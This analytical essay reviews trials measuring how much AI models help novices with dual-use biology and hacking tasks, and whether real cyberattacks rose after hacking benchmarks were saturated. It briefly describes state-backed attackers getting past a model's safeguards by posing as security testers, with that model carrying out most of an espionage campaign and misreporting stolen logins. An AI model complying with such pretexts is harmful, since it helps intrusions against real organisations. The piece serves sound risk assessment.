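In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave benchmark questions to people, the most direct way to measure how much of a model's benchmark performance carries over to its users. Fifty-seven novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. The novices with AI could use several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

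Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, although the paper's summary describes it as 4.16 times more accurate. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists.

The novices failed to use much of the models' ability. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI help scored 25%, while the models alone scored 49%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and they may have rejected good answers. They were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

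AI did not help on one task, for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53% and the other group scored 58%. The organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that AI helps novices largely by finding and explaining the right source.

The design had other weaknesses. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of staying in one randomly assigned group, and some had experience testing language models. Even so, the effect is too large and too consistent across tasks for these flaws to explain it.

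### In the laboratory

Early laboratory trials were too small to be conclusive. In 2024 Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory procedures and saw no sign of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to insert DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four in the o1 group and three in the internet group.

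Chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. In an earlier version of the Los Alamos study, volunteers frequently got instructions from the model to press a red button on equipment that had none.

The main evidence is the trial whose outcome forecasters had overestimated, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, and they were trained only in safety and how to use AI. Half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

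Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the much lower rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

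Results on the smaller steps look more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the organisers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

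Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but a doubling is still quite possible.

### Why the laboratory results are weaker

Both trials used models from mid-2025, so better models do not explain the difference between the computer tasks and the laboratory. Chance may explain some of it, because the low end of the range for the computer tasks corresponds to accuracy about 2.4 times as high, which is just inside the range for the laboratory.

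The trials' results also depend on how success was measured. On a written test, participants earn credit for each correct answer, and a wrong answer doesn't affect the others. In the laboratory, they had to complete all three core tasks, and a single wrong material could ruin days of work.

Some of the necessary knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, presumably because a video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like.

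Novices also had trouble getting good advice and recognising bad advice. The AI group requested its first DNA-assembly materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended wrong sequences and reagents. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, but participants who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

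### Is hands-on skill really the barrier?

The Los Alamos researchers argue that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, usually stops untrained people in biology. The large trial partly supports this view, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks despite having a laboratory, materials and eight weeks. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude from the published studies that practical know-how and physical execution are still substantial barriers.

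A 2025 RAND analysis disputes this. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, it argues that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts rarely write down, and that AI models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. But accurate written guidance does not show that a novice could follow it successfully, and novices in the large trial often did not get accurate guidance.

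The laboratory trials give somewhat better support to RAND's side. In Anthropic's pilot, the people with only the internet did surprisingly well. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI eventually succeeded. More than half of the internet group managed the cell-growing task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye.

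DNA assembly was much harder for novices, often because they didn't know which pieces of DNA to choose or which materials to order. Better models could remove that obstacle even if novices' manual skills didn't improve. On this reading, the small uplift in 2025 was partly due to errors by that year's models, and it could grow quickly as those errors disappear.

But if hands-on skill is a minor barrier, it is minor for people without AI as well. The danger would then be greater than experts had assumed, and AI's share of it would depend on how much of the missing information people could find without AI. None of the trials settles the dispute, because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and those stages may stop more people than the experiments do.

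### Hacking trials

The UK's AISI commissioned RAND to run a hacking trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three multi-stage simulated attacks to complete. Half the participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Most of the gains in completed attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most in the first stages. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give beginners the basic skills or the motivation to keep going.

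RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself, with two models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20. The operators gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process froze. People in the trial had almost always failed at the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours and the help of a chatbot.

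The second study had no human participants, so it did not measure how often novices succeed. But when an agent can carry out the whole attack, its user needs to do little more than install it and describe the goal. By the time the trial with people appeared on 28 May 2026, its main finding was already out of date.

A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box provides a larger but weaker comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams over 72 hours. The AI-assisted teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges as the human-only teams, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*. Teams chose whether to use AI, so better hackers may have been more likely to use it.

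### Who gains most

Among the top 5% of teams in the contest, the AI advantage fell from 3.2 times to 1.7 times. This result and RAND's figures of 18 and 5 percentage points suggest that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong hackers. But some weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI because they could not check its work or get it out of a loop.

In biology, people may need a little knowledge to benefit from AI help. Chan and colleagues think someone with basic university training could gain more than a complete novice, because that person can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it helped most where they knew least. One of them warned that this could be an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

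AI seems to help specialists mainly by saving them time. The median expert rated Mythos Preview's uplift 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders judged that no plan was both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. Experts in the subject could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic therefore sees the model as multiplying abilities that people already have.

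Groups can divide the work among members with different skills, so they may be able to act on better information more easily than a lone attacker can. Insiders may already have materials and permission to use them. States start from a high level and gain less in relative terms, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more for a state. Suppose AI raises a lone attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and a state's from 60% to 66%. The lone attacker's chance is multiplied by 5 and the state's by only 1.1, but the state gains 6 percentage points and the lone attacker gains 0.4. These claims about groups, insiders and states are based mostly on reasoning, because the large trials tested individuals with little experience.

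### How far to trust the trials

Trials take so long that AI models change before they end. The large laboratory trial used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and Hong and colleagues published it six months after the last session. The AI group received two new models that came out during the trial, so it did not have the same help throughout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such updates as a threat to a trial's validity, along with comparison groups that secretly use AI. Four people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

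Participants also differ from attackers. As McCaslin and colleagues note, researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which characteristics matter. A paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone with a cause. The laboratory trial also barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, both of which a real attacker could do. These differences suggest the trial understated what a determined person could achieve, but the free laboratory and materials made the task easier than it would be for an attacker.

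The trials are harder to compare because their safeguards differed. In RAND's hacking trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up questions. In the trial of computer-based biology tasks, about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The laboratory trial and Anthropic's planning trials used models with safeguards removed or reduced, so they are better evidence of what the models could do than of what the public could get from them.

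Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be. The *Principles and Guidelines* set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. The cell-growing results, with p-values from about 0.02 to 0.06, would not meet it. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the usual 0.05 but want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting any effect big enough to matter for safety. They also want researchers to show that an effect is small before calling a model safe. Their approach is more sensible for decisions about safeguards, because a small trial can easily miss a real danger.

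### What a top score implies

A top score on a written biology test is good evidence that the model can help novices give better answers and write better plans, but much weaker evidence that they will complete the work. The laboratory trial is especially useful because participants could use o3, the model that had matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts had associated that result with a fivefold rise in the risk of a deadly epidemic. The pooled estimate for novices in the laboratory makes an effect above 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely. The two figures measure different things, since the forecast also covered skilled attackers and the general pace of AI, but the trial is evidence against justifying a fivefold rise by what novices can do in a laboratory.

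That evidence applies to the models of 2025. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift. A new laboratory trial with current models would best show whether novices now complete more of the work.

In hacking, a top score is more direct evidence that a model makes users more capable, if the test covers a whole attack and the user can run the model as an agent. A top score on short puzzles is weaker evidence, because the user may still have to combine the steps into an attack.

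Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. Their formula is a weighted sum of scores:

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + …

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. The formula could save a lot of time but, like SaferAI's Cybench curve, it gives the same result for all models that have saturated its benchmarks.

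## Whether attacks and losses have risen as tests were beaten

Uplift trials measure how much AI models help volunteers. If the models that saturate the tests also help criminals and spies, real-world attacks and losses should eventually rise. Hacking is the easier field to check, because attacks happen every day and several organisations count them.

### What each view predicts

People who treat saturation as a warning expect attacks to increase after a delay. Most attackers can't use a restricted model like Claude Mythos Preview, so they have to wait for a similar model that anyone can download, or for a public one whose safeguards they can get past. Then they need time to build it into their tools, and victims need time to notice the attacks. A delay of six months to a year seems reasonable. Without some limit on the delay, no evidence could count against the prediction.

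People who rely on risk models expect an AI system's effect on crime to depend mainly on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it online, but about $0.3 billion if the company vetted its customers. If those estimates are right, its release to a small group in April 2026 should have had no visible effect on crime statistics.

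Sceptics expect no regular connection between when tests are saturated and when harm rises. Their view gains support if attackers were already using AI seriously before the tests were saturated, or if attacks rose because of abilities that those tests don't measure.

| Date | Tests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI's best model solves 76% of the company's capture-the-flag tasks | Anthropic reports a spying campaign carried out largely by its own model |
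| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 100% on Cybench | Attackers exploit a flaw that an AI agent had found, within four days of its disclosure |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | The number of new flaws that attackers exploit within a month holds steady through June |
| June 2026 | An open-weight model matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks | The Five Eyes warn of a transformation within months |
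| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench | No rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches |
| November 2026 | – | The NCSC reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models broke through Zero Energy | Too early to tell |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The attackers got around the model's safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. The model also made mistakes, and some of the login details it reported obtaining didn't work.

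Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, when the best models could solve only about half of Cybench, so serious misuse began before the benchmark was saturated. The campaign is also evidence that hacking benchmarks are relevant to real attacks, since a model with a middling score did most of the work in real intrusions. But the users were state-backed professionals, so the case is weak evidence about whether a beginner could have succeeded with such a model.

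### The "marked rise" of autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that a comparable rise in cyberattacks had not yet appeared. But two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described an NCSC blog post about attacks since September in which criminals used "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs, originally built for authorised security testing, that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself.

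The most prominent framework was Artex, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks the NCSC saw caused downtime and others gave intruders access they could use for further activity.

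The timing fits the warning fairly well, but the details fit less well. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. Many attackers ran cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers. They gained speed, thoroughness and low cost, but they were not using the skill that the hardest tests measure, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software.

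In the formula for expected harm, most of that gain is in the number of attempts per attacker. That factor was never the largest contributor to the rise in harm in SaferAI's estimates. The NCSC's account is a reason to doubt that ranking, although the word "marked" does not quantify the change.

When the NCSC's annual review came out earlier in November, experts had reportedly seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. This is compatible with a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which shows that attackers have adopted AI but not that they are carrying out more attacks overall. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in August, all by hand, and 1,050 in October, 300 of them with AI agents. AI-assisted attacks have risen from zero to 300, but the total has risen by only 5%, because most of the 300 come from people who would have attacked anyway.

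### Counting exploited flaws

Nobody has a reliable count of all attacks, so researchers often count software flaws instead. The security company VulnCheck had recorded 100,222 newly published flaws for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tally, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

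VulnCheck also says that attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, or 1,363 so far in 2026. The total number of flaws has doubled, so a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. At the same share, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the 48,150 flaws from 2025.

The percentage is questionable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which raises the published total without making anyone less safe. The catalogues also record the date somebody listed a flaw as exploited, which may be long after the first attack.

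Other counts give different answers:

- **Cisco Talos**, the network company's threat research unit, compared published flaws with the US government's list of exploited ones. Over a year, the first rose 105% and the second 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
- **Google** counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports. That is 67% more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's increase as almost 100%.

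All of these figures rose, by between roughly a third and a doubling. Some of that could be ordinary variation. Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, fell from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024, then rose to 90 in 2025, according to *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026). But a rise of 67% would be large compared with those changes, and Google's researchers think attackers are increasingly using AI to study patches and work out how to exploit the flaws those patches fix. They attribute the 2026 increase to fast use of high-risk exploits rather than to a large number of new zero-days.

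The best-known reassuring statistic is that few of the flaws AI helped to find are known to have been exploited. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that by mid-2026 VulnCheck had confirmed exploitation of 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Anthropic's programme for searching software with Mythos Preview had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published entries and one had been exploited.

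These figures are good evidence that AI discovery had not led to a wave of attacks on the newly found flaws. But they classify flaws by who found them, so they tell us little about attackers' use of AI. If a criminal uses an AI agent to exploit a flaw that a person found in 2019, the case isn't counted among the 14.

VulnCheck's figures on speed are also mixed. The median time from publication of a flaw to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Part of that drop may be a side effect of the surge, because when many more flaws are recent, exploited flaws tend to be recent too, even if attackers work no faster. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. These two figures matter more than the median for a company that installs updates within a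 month.

Counts of published attack code are also a weak measure of whether attacks have risen. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, already 87% of its total for 2025. But Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-generated exploits are now common for prominent flaws, and that entries are usually rejected because they contain no exploit.

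### What attackers can get

Developers of closed models can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded an open-weight model. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough estimate of how long it takes, after a test is beaten, for the ability to become widely available without safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with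 Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a gap of 4 to 7 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, and the older gap of 6 to 10 months would have meant 2.4 to 4.4 times as long.

Recent events offer a plausible timeline for the view that benchmark saturation warns of growing misuse. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench in February, an open model matched it on short tasks in June, and the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, about seven months after the saturation. But this is only one sequence, and resellers of closed models also played a part. The 2025 campaign did not need an open model.

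If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have reached its level between August and November 2026. AISI advises against this extrapolation because its comparison does not predict whether open models can repeat the unusually large jump of April 2026. If they do repeat it, 2027 will be a better test of the warning about misuse than 2026 was.

Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for 117 attempts with Claude or about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this range than a Claude model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. But against thousands of poorly maintained targets, the number of attempts may matter more than the model's skill.

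### Do attackers need the new ability?

Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals have little reason to ask a model for new flaws, because they can still break into enough companies through old ones. They want easy money and will not do extra work unless forced to. Sanabria had seen good evidence that attackers use AI to write deceptive emails, copy websites and run parts of attacks, but not that AI-made zero-days were becoming normal.

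Other data support this. Talos found that more than a third of the flaws under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier. Zero Day Clock's decoy-machine data for the first week of September 2026 show attackers still trying flaws published in 2017 and 2018. Attackers can also reuse one flaw against many victims, so the number of exploited flaws could stay the same while the number of break-ins grows.

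Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes at least one exception, the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the flaw beforehand.

The argument about old flaws is persuasive as an explanation of why crime figures have not followed results on the hardest tests, but much less so as a reason for calm. If old flaws are enough, an attacker needs only a model that can exploit them cheaply, and open models apparently already can. Sanabria allows for this and expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to carry out a whole attack.

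Sanabria was writing about a benchmark from the consulting firm Booz Allen that requires a model to take over a Windows network. When the benchmark was first released, only a version of Mythos fully passed. GPT-6 Astra did too less than a week later, and Sanabria reads the published charts as showing that GLM-5.2 sometimes reached the goal. Sanabria suspected that high running costs might still deter attackers, but AISI's prices make that unlikely for the open models.

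### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity argues that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers discover flaws first. In a British government pilot, AI found hundreds of potential security problems in live government systems, some of them critical. According to Martin, the NCSC's annual review concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the systems and can monitor and change them, but that they will lose it if they don't invest.

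Talos expects the surge in newly found flaws to pass. Models had been searching decades of old code for known types of flaw and had not discovered a new type. Talos compares this with format string flaws, which researchers identified in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. Once models have searched the old code and developers use them to check new code before release, there should be fewer flaws left to find. The comparison holds only if models don't start to discover new types of flaw. Talos's parent company also sells security products, so Talos has a commercial interest in how companies respond in the meantime.

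The NCSC's Dave Chismon gives two reasons why AI might help attackers more than defenders. The first is that defenders risk breaking live systems. The second is that attacks are easier to automate, because an AI agent can tell whether an exploit worked, while defence often has no clear sign of success.

Finding a flaw also protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers find the flaw. In February 2026, an autonomous research agent made by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in widely used remote-access software. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. Although this was a success for defensive AI, the discovery still led to break-ins at organisations that had not updated in time.

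More discoveries can make this delay longer. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws when the advisories came out, but administrators can't easily tell in advance which flaws will matter. Volunteers who maintain free software have less capacity than Microsoft. Since 26 October the curl project has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them.

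Open-weight models can also help both attackers and defenders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports the common argument for them, that wide access lets more researchers look for weaknesses, but concludes that they favour attackers overall and that nobody can recall them after release.

Evidence to the middle of 2026 suggests that defenders are ahead in finding vulnerabilities. It does not show that they are ahead in installing fixes, the stage at which most of the harm arises. The NCSC says that standard security practices would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that the AI agents are easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be harder to detect. These findings are more reassuring for organisations with competent security staff than for small companies without any.

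### Money lost

Losses would be a better measure of harm than flaws, but the figures are published late. The FBI releases its annual total of reported losses the following year, so the total for 2026, when models first saturated the main hacking tests, will not appear until 2027.

Earlier totals show how hard that figure will be to interpret. Losses reported to the FBI rose by a third, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, when the best models solved only about 15% of Cybench. Much of the total is fraud, which may depend on AI-written messages and cloned voices but has little to do with capture-the-flag puzzles like Cybench's. In Anterola and colleagues' model, even unrestricted access to Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm, or 14% of their global baseline, which is a smaller percentage rise than the FBI recorded in 2024.

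### Biological misuse

For biology, the public record contains almost no data on attacks or losses to compare with test results. Models outscored expert virologists on written questions in April 2025, and a year and a half later researchers still described the first major AI-enabled biological attack as a future event.

Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in its combat and daily operations. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, but not to transform terrorism overnight. This is evidence of intent and willingness to adopt AI, but it does not show that anyone has come closer to a biological weapon. Failed or abandoned attempts may never become public.

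### How much a missing rise proves

Before the NCSC's November report, months of beaten tests with no visible surge in attacks were only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because slow adoption and slow reporting could hide a rise. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that saturation leads to many more attacks. If it does, these delays would still hide the rise for the first five months 70% of the time. If it doesn't, no rise would appear 95% of the time. Seeing no rise should then lower the estimate only to 42%. If a report like the NCSC's is twice as likely if saturation does lead to many more attacks, it would raise the estimate to 60%. Neither observation should change anyone's mind by much unless they think the delays are short.

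Reporting delays affect every count. The US government adds a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities only when it has evidence that attackers have used it, so flaws disclosed in autumn 2026 may appear on the list much later. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its totals for past years can change as investigators discover old incidents.

It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI, since a deceptive email doesn't show who or what wrote it. The NCSC could recognise the autumn attacks partly because the agents were noisy, so a careful attacker with a better model might leave no sign of AI use. Counts of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably miss the most skilled users. The counts can also be too high if investigators attribute any fast, automated attack to AI, and they can rise only because investigators look for AI more often than they did a year earlier.

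For rare catastrophes, the lack of a trend is even weaker evidence, because 50 years without a major biological attack would be consistent with a yearly risk of either 0.3% or 1.5%.

Predicting what an attack would look like is one way to make such claims testable. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues at and around the centre. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

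The predictions concern how an attack would happen, so years without one would not refute them, and they don't show how likely an attack is. But if one does happen, investigators could compare the predictions with the facts to learn which failures of access, safeguards or oversight mattered, something they could not learn from a benchmark score recorded beforehand.
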